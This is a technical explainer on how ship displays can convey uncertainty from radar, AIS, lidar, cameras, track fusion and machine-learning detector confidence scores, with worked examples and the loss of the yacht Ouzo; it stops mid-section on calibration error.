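# Displaying sensor uncertainty and machine-learning detection confidence to ship operators

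## What does a ship operator have to judge, and what can each sensor see?

Ships detect other traffic by radar, by the radio broadcasts that other ships send about themselves, and increasingly by cameras and laser scanners whose output a computer interprets. All of these sources are uncertain. A radar echo may come from a wave, a boat may be a hundred metres from where the screen shows it, and software may mistake a buoy for a sailing boat. Engineers can quantify much of this uncertainty, for example as a margin of error around a position or a score from 0 to 1 beside a label. An uncertainty cue is any mark, colour, number or sound that indicates to the operator how uncertain the system's output is. Designers of ship displays have to decide which cues to use, in what form, and whether they improve navigation.

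### The operator's task

The person in charge of a ship may no longer be on board. A remote operator supervises or steers the ship from elsewhere, usually a remote operations centre (ROC) ashore. For example, the marine survey company OMS Group employs certified master mariners to run uncrewed survey vessels from a centre in Singapore (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls a ship that can operate to some degree without anyone on board controlling it a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). The first version of an international code for such ships now exists.

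Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* describes a shift from one operator per vessel towards operators who each supervise many, intervening when needed and steering less. In the SEAMLESS research project, which Krogness describes in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, the shore crew's screens normally show only the most critical information. When a ship meets a difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full overview of that ship. This depends on the ship's software recognising the difficulty, so the crew gets no alert about a kayak that no sensor has picked up.

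The same problem arises on a crewed bridge with an automated lookout. Jokela and Kauvo (2023), in *Electronic Lookout Technical Requirements*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, describe such a system as a tireless observer that raises an alarm when it detects something out of the ordinary, so that the officer of the watch has to walk about less. They also quote the international rules, under which a lookout must watch for shipwrecked persons, wrecks and debris as well as ships. Blanke, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Outlook for Navigation*, examined whether a machine can match the average human at this task, on behalf of authorities considering a temporarily unattended bridge.

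Whether ashore or aboard, the operator must keep judging whether the autonomy's picture is complete and correct, or whether to intervene. Checking that it is correct means questioning each symbol on the screen. Checking that it is complete is harder, because the operator must question the areas where the screen shows nothing. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) repeats a warning from the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) that humans make poor monitors and, if they have too little to do, find something else to occupy them.

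### From an echo to a symbol on the screen

Suppose a ten-metre fibreglass boat is a few miles ahead of a cargo ship. The boat has no radar reflector and no Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The cargo ship's radar beam sweeps across the boat every few seconds, and a little energy comes back. If the echo is strong enough, the radar registers a detection, which is a single sensor's report that something is there at a given moment. Camera detections come from a machine-learning detector, which searches each frame for patches that resemble the boats in its training images. It gives each patch a box, a label and a score that is not necessarily a probability.

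A single detection is weak evidence of a boat, because wave crests also produce detections. Tracking software joins successive detections into a track, which is a running estimate of the boat's position and motion. From the track it calculates the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance that the two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed. Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one set of tracks. For the small boat, the radar might supply the distance and the camera the label, provided the software correctly matches both reports to the same boat. The display then draws a symbol for the boat, unless the boat's score is below the threshold for showing it.

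The system can be wrong in four ways. It can miss a boat and report nothing. It can raise a false alarm by drawing a boat where there is only a breaking wave. It can attach the wrong label, calling the boat a buoy, so that the operator expects it to stay where it is. Or it can put the boat in the wrong position, so that a close pass looks like a comfortable one. Lowering a threshold turns some misses into detections and adds false alarms, but a miss can arise at any stage: the echo was too weak, the tracker discarded it as a wave, the fusion software merged it with a bigger ship nearby, or the display filtered it out. In each case, the boat has no symbol of its own on the display for the operator to question.

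### Radar

A marine radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. It measures distance well but direction less accurately. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004), resolution MSC.192(79), applies to radars installed on ships since July 2008 and requires a bearing accuracy of 1°. At three nautical miles (a nautical mile, NM, is 1,852 m), an error of one degree shifts the small boat's displayed position almost 100 m sideways. Ships use two radar frequency bands. X-band, around 9 GHz, gives a sharper picture and detects small objects better. S-band, around 3 GHz, works better in rain and sea clutter, which is the echoes from waves.

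The resolution also fixes the distances at which a radar must pick up particular objects:

| Object | Height above sea | X-band | S-band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 11 NM | 11 NM |
| Small vessel with a standard radar reflector | 4 m | 5.0 NM | 3.7 NM |
| Typical navigation buoy | 3.5 m | 4.6 NM | 3.0 NM |
| 10 m vessel without a reflector | 2 m | 3.4 NM | 3.0 NM |
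| Typical channel marker | 1 m | 2.0 NM | 1.0 NM |

A ship making 19 knots covers 3.4 NM in a little under eleven minutes, which is enough time to respond to the small boat. But that range assumes generous conditions, with an antenna 15 m above the water, no rain and no sea clutter, and the radar passes if it indicates the object in eight sweeps out of ten. The resolution sets no ranges for worse weather. It states that performance will fall and requires the manufacturer to give the loss in the user manual for light and heavy rain and for sea states 2 and 5.

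The table has no row for a kayak, a swimmer or a floating container. The channel marker is the closest match for a kayak, but a kayak is probably harder for radar to detect because it is plastic and its paddler sits less than a metre above the water. Radar can detect only a swimmer's wet head, which disappears behind each wave. A half-submerged container is made of steel, which reflects well, but most of the steel is under water and waves wash over the rest. A small fibreglass yacht's hull reflects little, so its radar return depends on its mast, its fittings and any reflector it carries.

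Clutter controls make this worse. They remove wave echoes from the screen, along with any other echo that is no stronger. IMO does require something like an uncertainty cue here, a clear and permanent indication of how far the operator or the automatic control has turned up the gain and the clutter suppression. But this shows only the setting, and the watchkeeper still has to work out what sort of boat that setting might remove from the screen.

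### AIS and lidar

An AIS receiver records what the other ship transmits rather than sensing the ship itself. It typically gives a position accurate to about 10 m, at long range and in nearly any weather. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, list its weak points as radio interference, false signals and crews who switch it off. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (2022) notes that small boats typically carry no AIS and are also harder for radar to detect, so the two standard instruments tend to miss the same boats. A container or a swimmer without a beacon transmits nothing, so neither appears on AIS.

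Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. Liu and colleagues give it a range resolution of about 2 cm, far finer than any radar on their list, and recommend it for berthing. It works only at short to medium range, and rain, snow, haze, strong light and reflections off the water interfere with it. The points also spread apart with distance. At an angular resolution of 0.05°, the coarser end of the range they give, neighbouring points are about 17 cm apart at 200 m and nearly 90 cm apart at 1 km, so a swimmer's head could fall between them. A kayak or a container close alongside should show up well in calm, clear weather, but by then a large ship has very little room to act.

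### Daylight cameras

A daylight camera records an object's direction precisely and, unlike radar, shows what the object looks like. It measures distance poorly, and its maximum range depends on how many pixels the object fills.

Jokela and Kauvo tested this from the shore, at the Harmaja pilot station off Helsinki, in February and March 2023. They pointed three zoom cameras at passing ships and ran the images through YOLOv5, a widely used object detector that they had trained on vessels. The detector found the ferry *MyStar*, of 50,629 gross tonnage, at about 19 km with a confidence of 0.38, and the smallest detected image of the ship was 7 by 11 pixels. A display that hid everything below 0.5 would have left *MyStar* out. The detector found another large ferry, *Viking XPRS*, at 20 km with a confidence of 0.67. They conclude that present cameras can reach the ranges a lookout needs. That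 seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from two ferries. Both distances fall slightly short of the 20.4 km that their own requirements set for ships of this size. They used only clear-weather images, taken on a nearly windless day in the *MyStar* case, and they report no measured range for any small craft.

For small craft they use the same distances as for radar, so the camera must find a ten-metre boat at 3.4 NM, or 6.3 km. They ask for a forward view of 120° and at least 70 pixels per degree. At 70 pixels per degree, a boat standing 2 m out of the water is between one and two pixels high at 6.3 km, and about six pixels long if it lies side-on. Zooming in puts more pixels on the boat but narrows the view. Tervo and Lehtovaara's *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* describes a trial by the equipment maker ABB in which a camera at 30x zoom could still pick up a pleasure boat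 at 6.8 km, in clear weather, from a stationary ship. At that zoom the camera covers 2.3°, so it would need more than fifty views to cover the 120° arc. The boats in the trial went to set distances, so whoever aimed the camera presumably knew where to aim it.

ABB's comparison with human eyesight needs the same care. For a boat 4.7 m long and 1 m high, Tervo and Lehtovaara give a range of 3.8 km for the camera, 1.7 km for a lookout looking almost straight at the boat, and 100 m for a lookout looking 30° to the side. The human figures are estimates based on the minimum eyesight standard for deck officers. The camera figures for the three smallest boats rise in exact proportion to the boats' height, which suggests that they too come from geometry rather than three separate measurements. The drop from 1.7 km to 100 m still matters, because a lookout cannot look everywhere at once.

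Sea and light conditions also limit what a camera can detect. *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* (2016) lists waves, wakes and foam among the main difficulties, because software that looks for whatever differs from the background must handle a background that is always moving. This makes it hard to detect a kayak among whitecaps, or a container that shows one dark edge between waves. Fog and darkness reduce contrast. Glare can saturate the sensor, and the camera then loses all objects in part or all of its view. Jokela and Kauvo therefore require the system to assess its own performance and report it to the officer of the watch, and they limit the whole electronic lookout to daylight or bright twilight and to winds of no more than Beaufort force 3, a gentle breeze.

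### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera detects the heat that objects give off, so it works in the dark. People stand out well against cold water, which makes it the best of the five sensors for detecting a swimmer or a kayaker, at least at close range. The number of pixels again limits its range. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023), which deals with searches from the air, treats a person in the water as a target half a metre square and requires at least 3 by 3 pixels on it. Liu and colleagues give 640 by 512 pixels as the usual size of a thermal image. With a 30° field of view, such a camera would meet this requirement out to only about 200 m, which a ship at 19 knots covers in about twenty seconds. The viewing angle is also lower from a ship's bridge than from an aircraft, so waves hide more of the body.

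A thermal camera may pick up a fibreglass yacht by the heat of its engine or crew, but a container that has drifted for days is probably close to sea temperature and therefore harder to detect. The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* describes field trials in the German Bight in which a buoy was hard to make out on a night-vision screen, even for an observer concentrating continuously. Waves, rain and spray also hid the small light on a man-overboard device or left it visible for only a split second at a time. According to the report, a half-afloat container or a whale is likely to be similarly hard to see. Automatic highlighting helped the crew on those trips, but it can only mark objects that the sensor picks up.

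### The loss of the *Ouzo*

Crewed ships miss small craft too. In February 2005 the bulk carrier *Goa* collided with a yacht off Newcastle, Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Bulk carrier and sailing vessel collide off Newcastle, New South Wales* (2006) attributes the collision to a poor lookout and the yacht's poor visibility to radar. The best-documented case is that of the *Ouzo*, a 7.75 m yacht that sailed from the Isle of Wight on the night of 20 August 2006 with three experienced men on board. All three died, and searchers never found the boat. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the loss of the sailing yacht Ouzo* (2007) gives the investigators' firm opinion that the ferry *Pride of Bilbao* either struck the yacht or passed so close that the wash swamped or capsized her.

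The ferry had two working radars, an officer of the watch and a dedicated lookout. The lookout first noticed a dim light when the yacht was about 300 m ahead, half a minute away at the ferry's 19 knots. He had been on the bridge for around ten minutes, which was too short for his eyes to adapt fully to the dark. White light was leaking from the chartroom behind him, and his light-sensitive glasses blocked at least a fifth of the light reaching his eyes. The radars never showed the yacht. Investigators who replayed the recorded X-band picture found no sign of it, even though they knew where to look.

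Yet a shore radar, also X-band, had probably followed the same yacht out of harbour earlier that evening. When MAIB hired a nearly identical boat, the shore radar picked it up clearly in sheltered water, even without a reflector, but off the south of the island the wind was force 4 to 5 and the sea moderate. A probability of detection, the chance that a system reports an object that is really there, therefore means little without the kind of object, the range and the conditions. The electronic lookout that Jokela and Kauvo specify would not have helped that night, because both the darkness and the wind were outside its limits. AIS on the yacht would not have helped either, because the ferry's radar did not display AIS information.

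After the encounter, the officer saw a red light off the ferry's quarter and assumed that it was the yacht's and that the yacht was safely clear. MAIB concluded from the relative positions that the light could not have been the yacht's. The officer had matched a real observation to the wrong object, and fusion software can make the same mistake.

The officer last looked at the radar three minutes before the lookout's call, when the yacht was about a mile ahead. He saw nothing close on the screen and went back to the chartroom. The radar was on its 12-mile range with automatic clutter suppression. Good practice in waters with small craft would have been to switch to manual control from time to time and search for weak echoes, but the radar experts MAIB consulted thought it unlikely that the radars could have separated *Ouzo* from the clutter at all.

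## In which ways can a fused track be uncertain?

The radars on *Pride of Bilbao* never showed the yacht, so the watch had no symbol to judge. When the software does produce a track, it can be wrong in four ways. The position or motion may be wrong, there may be no boat, some of the detections may have come from another object, or the latest report may be old, so that the track shows where the boat used to be. Trackers routinely calculate the position error and the probability that the object exists. Misassigned detections and old reports are harder to quantify, and they can make the calculated figures look far better than they should.

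### Position and velocity

The core of a track is its state, a short list of numbers that describes the boat at one moment. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) describes a tracker that followed an inflatable boat at a marina in Cyprus. Its state is typical and has four numbers:

x = (east position, north position, east velocity, north velocity)

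Between measurements, the tracker predicts the boat's position by assuming that it keeps its last velocity. The boat may turn or speed up, so the tracker also allows for random acceleration, with a default standard deviation of 3 m/s². This makes the estimate less certain until the next measurement arrives.

A second set of numbers, the covariance, describes how large the errors in the state are likely to be. For each of the four numbers it holds a variance, which is the square of the standard deviation (sigma, or σ). For each pair it holds a figure for whether their errors tend to occur together. Take a boat to the north-east whose bearing is poorly known. If it is really farther north than the track puts it, it is probably farther west too, because a bearing error swings it around the ship. In symbols, with x for the true state and x̂ for the estimate, the covariance is

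P = E[(x − x̂)(x − x̂)ᵀ]

where E is the average over all the errors that could have occurred, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a four-by-four table.

An error ellipse needs only the position part of that table, a two-by-two block that can be called C. With p̂ for the estimated position, the ellipse consists of all points p for which

(p − p̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (p − p̂) = k²

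The ellipse is longest in the direction where the position is least certain. Its half-lengths along the long and short axes are k√λ₁ and k√λ₂. The eigenvalues of C, λ₁ and λ₂, are the variances along those axes, and the designer chooses k. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the boat lies inside the ellipse with probability 1 − e^(−k²/2).

A one-sigma ellipse (k = 1) has about a 39% probability of containing the boat, so the boat is more likely to be outside it than inside. The familiar 68% for one sigma applies to error along a single line, whereas an ellipse has to contain the error in two directions. An ellipse that contains the boat 95% of the time needs a k of about 2.45 and covers six times the area. Both ellipses are correct for the same track, so an ellipse can't be interpreted without its percentage.

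### How a camera and a radar combine

A camera can judge a boat's distance only from how far below the horizon it appears. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shipboard system that fuses AIS, radar and a camera, with the camera 12.5 m above the water and 1,920 pixels covering about 63°. For a boat two nautical miles away, a sideways error of one pixel shifts the boat's estimated position by about 2.4 m. An error of one pixel up or down shifts it by about 700 m, because the sea between 1.8 and 2.2 nautical miles away is only one pixel tall in the image. The ship's pitching would add to this error. The system therefore uses vertical position in the image only to decide which ship is which, and takes the distance from radar and AIS.

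Suppose a radar and a camera both detect a small boat at 2.0 miles. The radar's error is 20 m in range and 1° in bearing, which is 65 m sideways at that distance. The camera's error is 700 m in range and 0.1° in bearing, or 6.5 m sideways. These errors are illustrative one-sigma values.

The software first converts both detections to positions on the same map at the same moment, each with its own covariance. The radar's ellipse lies across the line of sight and the camera's lies along it. The software then checks that both detections fall close enough to the track's predicted position to belong to the same boat. If they do, it averages them, and in each direction it weights each sensor in inverse proportion to its variance. Sideways, the camera's weight is

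65² / (65² + 6.5²) = 0.99

so if the radar puts the boat 60 m to the right of the camera's line, the fused position is only 0.6 m to the right of it. In range the weights reverse, and the radar gets more than 99.9%. The new variance in each direction follows from

1/σ² = 1/σ²(radar) + 1/σ²(camera)

which gives about 6.5 m sideways and 20 m in range. The fused ellipse has a tenth of the area of the radar's. A Kalman filter, the standard method for this step, treats the track's own prediction as one more source and weights it in the same way.

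The formula for the new variance includes each sensor's assumed error but not the distance between the two reports. If the radar and the camera report positions 200 m apart and the software still accepts them as one boat, the fused ellipse is just as small as if the positions had matched.

### How sure is a CPA of 0.2 miles?

A watchkeeper usually cares more about how close a vessel will come than about where it is now. Velocity errors matter most here because their effect on the predicted position grows with time. Suppose another vessel is 2.0 miles away and approaching at a relative speed of 10 knots, and the screen shows a CPA of 0.2 miles. The relative course, which is the vessel's direction of motion as seen from one's own ship, is uncertain by 3° (one sigma).

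At a range of 2.0 miles, a CPA of 0.2 miles means that the relative course points 5.7° to one side of own ship, since 2.0 × sin 5.7° = 0.2. One degree of error changes the passing distance by 2.0 × cos 5.7° × π/180, or about 0.035 miles, so 3° changes it by about 0.10 miles. The possible passing distances therefore follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.2 miles and a sigma of 0.10 miles, where negative values mean that the vessel passes on the other side. The vessel has about a 17% chance of passing within 0.1 miles and about a 3% chance of passing ahead when the screen indicates astern, or vice versa. The screen shows "0.2", but the 95% range runs from roughly zero to 0.4 miles. The closest approach is twelve minutes away, so the estimate has time to improve.

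An error of only half a knot in the sideways velocity produces an uncertainty of 3° at a relative speed of 10 knots and 6° at 5 knots.

IMO's radar resolution sets limits on these errors for ships of up to 30 knots. The radar must meet the limits 95% of the time once it has tracked a vessel steadily for one minute and for three minutes. Where the table gives both a speed and a percentage, the larger applies.

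| Steady tracking | Relative course | Relative speed | CPA | Time to CPA | True course | True speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11° | 1.5 knots or 10% | 1.0 NM | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 3 minutes | 3° | 0.8 knots or 1% | 0.3 NM | 0.5 min | 5° | 0.5 knots or 1% |

The 3° in the table is a 95% figure and corresponds to a sigma of about 1.5°, half the uncertainty in the example. With that smaller error, the chance of passing within 0.1 miles falls from one in six to about 3%. But the same row also allows an error of 0.3 miles in the CPA, so a radar can meet the standard and still show "0.2" for a vessel on a collision course. The allowed CPA error after one minute of tracking is 1 mile. According to the resolution, accuracy may also drop significantly just after the radar starts to track a vessel or when either ship manoeuvres, which is when a watchkeeper most needs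 the CPA.

### Existence

A track can also be uncertain because there may be no boat there, which an ellipse doesn't show. Petersen and Beard (2021), in *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups*, explain that a tracker needs a separate figure for this because, in heavy clutter, it starts many tracks from echoes that came from no target and must tell them from the real one. Integrated probabilistic data association (IPDA) gives each track an existence probability and revises it after every scan. The tracker confirms the track when the probability rises above one threshold and deletes it when the probability falls below another.

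The revision depends on the probability of detection, P_D, that the designers have assumed for the boat. It also depends on the gate, the area around the predicted position within which the tracker accepts detections. P_G is the probability that a detection of the boat falls inside the gate. If a scan leaves the gate empty, the existence probability p becomes

p(new) = (1 − P_D P_G) p / (1 − P_D P_G p)

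This is the form given in *Domain-Knowledge-Aided Airborne Ground Moving Targets Tracking* (2023), a paper on airborne radar, and the rule is the same at sea. It is easier to follow in odds. If the gate is wide enough that P_G is close to 1, each empty scan multiplies the odds that the boat exists by 1 − P_D. A track with an existence probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. With a P_D of 0.9, one empty scan cuts them to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 0.47. The result depends heavily on P_D:

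| Empty scans in a row | P_D = 0.9 | P_D = 0.5 | P_D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

(The full method also lowers the probability slightly before each scan, because the boat may have left the area.) A detection inside the gate raises the odds again, especially when it is close to the predicted position and clutter is sparse. If a detected boat is twenty times as likely as clutter to produce an echo at that spot, and P_D is 0.9, the echo raises the probability from 0.08 back to 0.62.

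The main weakness of the existence probability is that it depends on an assumed P_D. A value of 0.9 suits a ship, but a kayak in a moderate sea might return an echo in only half of the scans. Two consecutive scans would then both miss the kayak a quarter of the time, and the existence probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.08. A display that hides tracks below 0.1 would drop a real kayak after about five seconds. *Estimation of Target Detectability for Maritime Target Tracking in the PDA Framework* (2019) describes this problem for ships, whose detectability changes with the sea state and the angle from which the radar sees them. Losing these tracks may cause dangerous situations in collision avoidance, according to the paper. It proposes two versions of a method that estimates each target's detectability along with its existence, and both did significantly better than conventional IPDA.

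Later trackers add a visibility state, which indicates whether the sensor can currently see the target (Gaglione, 2024). *Multitarget Tracking with Multiple Models and Visibility* (2021) tested such a tracker on radar data from maritime collision-avoidance experiments. After several scans without a detection, the tracker can raise the probability that a boat is present but hidden, without concluding that it is gone. Krejčí, Kost and colleagues (2025) calculate each object's probability of detection (P_D) from the positions of all the others, because one object may block the sensor's view of another. For a kayak behind a ferry, P_D is close to zero, so the formula leaves the existence probability almost unchanged after a missed detection.

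That is the right behaviour for a tracker, but it makes the existence probability harder to interpret. A value of 0.9 may belong to a boat that the radar detected on its last sweep, or to one that has been hidden behind a ferry for a minute. To tell these cases apart, an operator also needs the time of the last detection. A boat that has never produced a track has no existence probability.

How soon a boat gets a track depends partly on the sensor. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* compared combinations of lidar, radar, daylight cameras and infrared cameras on boats that carried GPS receivers. The choice between radar and lidar could depend on whether it matters more to start tracks quickly or to avoid large numbers of false ones. Track-before-detect methods search the raw radar signal over several sweeps before applying any threshold,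 so echoes too weak to count as detections individually can together produce a track. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (2025) combines this approach with a conventional tracker for coastal radar, and notes that the computation required has largely kept such methods out of practical use.

### Detections from the wrong object

Before updating a track, the software has to decide which detections belong to it. Petersen and Beard divide the methods into hard association, which assigns at most one new detection to each track, and soft association, which can use several. The choice of method affects the ellipse. Suppose a boat passes a buoy, and the radar gives two equally plausible echoes 100 m apart, each with an error of 10 m.

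A hard association method picks one of the echoes. If it picks the buoy's, the track stays on the buoy while the boat moves on. Each sweep then adds another clean echo near the predicted position, so the uncertainty ellipse shrinks and the existence probability rises towards 1. The operator sees a small, steady, well-confirmed symbol on the buoy and possibly none on the boat.

A soft method such as probabilistic data association makes a copy of the track for each echo, updates each copy, and merges them, weighted by how likely each one is. The merged position is halfway between the boat and the buoy, where there is nothing, but its ellipse grows to about 51 m along the line between them, and both objects are within one sigma of its centre. The covariance therefore includes the doubt about association, but the operator cannot tell from the drawing whether a large ellipse comes from a poor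 sensor or from two candidate objects.

When there are several tracks, the software has to consider them together, because one detection cannot belong to two boats. The joint form of IPDA, which *Pedestrian Tracking by Probabilistic Data Association and Correspondence Embeddings* (2019) sets out for following people on video, goes through every permitted combination of tracks and detections and adds up the probabilities. As a side effect, the tracks of neighbouring objects can merge or push each other apart, which *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) analyses. Merging, or coalescence, is the known weakness of joint probabilistic data association, and repulsion is that of multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps several possible assignments open over many scans. Either would distort the estimated distance between two boats close together. Cameras can help because,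 as *Sensor Combinations* found, they separate objects that the radar has merged into one echo.

Matching AIS reports to radar tracks raises the same problem on a larger scale. NavEYE compares the latitude, longitude, speed and course of each pair, and divides each difference by an assumed standard deviation, which is 0.005 for both latitude and longitude. It accepts a pair as a possible match if the combined score is 3 or less. The position figures appear to be in degrees. If so, a report and a track 0.9 miles apart in latitude can still count as the same ship when their longitude, speed and course agree. The software then chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch. In open water, the correct pair will often be the only candidate. Near a fishing fleet, the software could match a trawler's AIS report to the radar echo of a small boat on a similar course, particularly if the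 trawler's own echo has dropped out. The screen would then no longer show the small boat as a separate object.

Habtemariam proposed letting a track carry several possible AIS identities, each with a probability, until later reports show which is correct. A display could show that a name is provisional.

### Old and mistaken AIS reports

AIS produces practically no false alarms, but Habtemariam notes that its reports arrive unpredictably and sometimes with very long gaps. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) fuses AIS with lidar, and its AIS reports arrived about once a minute. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 m in that time. If the ship turns by 30° just after a report, a tracker that relies on AIS alone and assumes a steady course will be off by about 190 m when the next report arrives.

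A delay that the software fails to correct is worse, because the ellipse does not show it. Suppose position errors have a sigma of 10 m for AIS and 30 m for radar, and the software treats a ten-second-old AIS report as current. At 12 knots, the ship moves 62 m in that time. The weighting rule gives AIS 90% of the weight, so even if the radar position is exactly right, the fused position is 56 m behind the ship. The fused sigma is 9.5 m, so the 95% ellipse has a radius of 23 m and the ship is well outside it.

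Correct timing takes work. In the Cyprus trial, the clocks of the camera, lidar and satellite receiver drifted apart and some samples went missing. The researchers aligned the recordings afterwards using moments that all three had captured, which a ship cannot do while under way. When the timing is right, AIS clearly improves tracking. In *Variations of Joint Integrated Data Association With Radar*, Hem compared processing AIS messages as they arrive with processing them in batches at fixed intervals, and all three versions tested tracked better than radar alone.

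The more weight a fused track gives AIS, the more harm a bad AIS report can do. Liu, Liang and colleagues designed NavEYE so that radar would count for more at close range, where it is most accurate, but the constants in their paper do not produce that result. The AIS variance is 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and the radar variance is 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ plus an amount that grows with distance, so AIS gets over 99.9% of the weight even at zero range, and the fused position is practically the AIS position. If a transponder reported its ship half a mile too far north, the report could still pass the matching test, and the symbol would appear half a mile from a good radar echo. AIS may have been accurate enough for this hardly to matter in the waters off Zhoushan, where they collected their data.

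NavEYE also prevents sudden jumps in position, speed and course when AIS or radar drops out. It extends the old fused track forward and blends it into the remaining source, with the old track's weight decaying exponentially. If the decay constant of 0.5 is per second, that weight falls to a tenth in under five seconds. Without those jumps, an operator might not notice that a source has been lost, so the display would have to show the loss in some other way.

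### What reaches the display

The trackers based on IPDA calculate a covariance and an existence probability for every track, and some add a visibility probability, so a display could use all of these. NavEYE's fusion equations produce a position, a speed and a course, but no covariance for the fused position and no existence probability. The system attaches the position, speed and course to the ship's image on the video, together with the ship's identity.

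IMO's resolution requires little more of an ordinary radar display. For a tracked radar target, the operator can call up the range, bearing, course, speed, CPA, time to CPA and the source of the data, but no margin of error for any of them. For an AIS target, the list includes the quality of the position. The radar must keep tracking any target that is clearly distinguishable in five out of ten scans. When it loses a target, it must alert the operator and mark the target's last position. The lost-target alarm for AIS can be switched off, but the display must then show that it is off.

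When a ship appears in both AIS and radar data, the display shows the AIS symbol and data by default. If the data from the two sources differ enough, the system must split them into two targets. The resolution specifies that no alarm should sound, so the operator has to notice the second symbol unaided. The operating instructions should state the accuracy of the tracking, its limits and any delays.

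## Does a detector's confidence score say how likely an object is to be real?

A score of 0.9 beside a boat only means there is a 90% chance that the boat is real if tests in similar conditions have shown that about 90% of objects with that score were real. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, reports that detectors based on neural networks generally fail such tests. Even a detector that passes gives no score to the objects it misses.

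### From an image to a scored box

A camera detector examines a large number of candidate positions in each frame and produces a short list of numbers for each. Kiefer, Žust and colleagues (2025), in *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025*, describe a competition whose entrants received a version of the YOLOv7 detector. Leaving aside an added estimate of distance, its list is

(c_x, c_y, w, h, p_obj, p_class 1, …, p_class n)

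The first four numbers give the centre, width and height of a box. The fifth is the detection confidence, the score for whether the box contains any object. The rest are classification confidences, one for each label the detector can assign.

Detectors of this family usually multiply the detection confidence by the highest classification confidence and report the product. A score of 0.36 could belong to an object that is almost certainly there but hard to name (0.9 × 0.4), or to a doubtful object that would clearly be a sailing boat if it existed (0.4 × 0.9). A threshold of 0.5 hides both, even though the first is a collision risk whatever it turns out to be. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) describes a challenge that avoided the problem by treating all eight types of moving obstacle as one class.

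Other systems use a second network to label what the detector finds. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, built one for the *GreenHopper*, a vessel meant to cross the Limfjord in Denmark autonomously. Their earlier detector finds "ships" and "buoys", and the new classifier assigns each detection one of seven finer labels, including "human / kayak". Its scores add up to 1 across the seven labels, so if the detector passes it a floating container, the container gets one of those labels.

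Training compares each score with a label of 1 (object) or 0 (no object) and penalises the difference. Kreis and Kiefer (2025), in *Real-Time Fusion of Visual and Chart Data for Enhanced Maritime Vision*, use a common penalty called binary cross-entropy. Suppose 100 patches of sea look alike to the detector and 70 of them contain a buoy. If the detector gives them all the score s, the average penalty is

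−0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = 0.7. In principle, then, training pushes the scores towards the actual frequencies. But a large network can memorise its training images, and it then reduces the penalty further by moving its scores towards 0 and 1. Lane gives this as the usual explanation for overconfident scores.

A system may also score only some of the objects in view. Kreis and Kiefer's system takes the buoys marked on the nautical chart that might be in view and scores each for whether it is visible in the image. A buoy missing from the chart gets no score, however clearly the camera shows it.

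### What happens to the other candidates

The software removes most candidates before they reach the display. It drops those that score below the threshold and then removes duplicates, because a detector usually proposes several boxes for the same boat. The second step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two yachts, one partly behind the other, might have boxes that are equally high, 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 10 pixels. The boxes share 30 of the 50 columns of pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring yacht's box. Detectors built on the DETR design, which Kreis and Kiefer adapted, do not use non-maximum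 suppression.

Developers sometimes add their own filters. In a thermal-camera challenge described in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026), the third-placed team discarded detections of navigational objects above the estimated skyline, which removed false alarms and improved its result.

Small boats can also become too small to detect when an image is shrunk before it reaches the detector. Kreis and Kiefer shrink each image to 960 by 540 pixels to save time. Under Jokela and Kauvo's requirements, a ten-metre boat 3.4 miles away is about six pixels long, and halving the image's width and height would leave three. According to *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision*, detectors light enough for small onboard computers performed worse mainly because their low fixed resolution made small obstacles hard to detect.

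### Checking scores against reality

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often its reports are correct, so about 80% of the reports scored 0.8 should be correct. To check this, a tester runs the detector on images in which people have marked every object, sorts the reports into bins by score, and works out the average score and the share of correct reports in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score, and a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal.

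Suppose a detector gives 100 reports a score of 0.9 and 70 of them are real. The point lies 0.2 below the diagonal, so the detector is overconfident. Suppose it also gives 300 reports a score of 0.3, of which 90 are real. That point is on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that *Cal-DETR* (2023) gives, averages the gaps and weights each bin by its number of reports:

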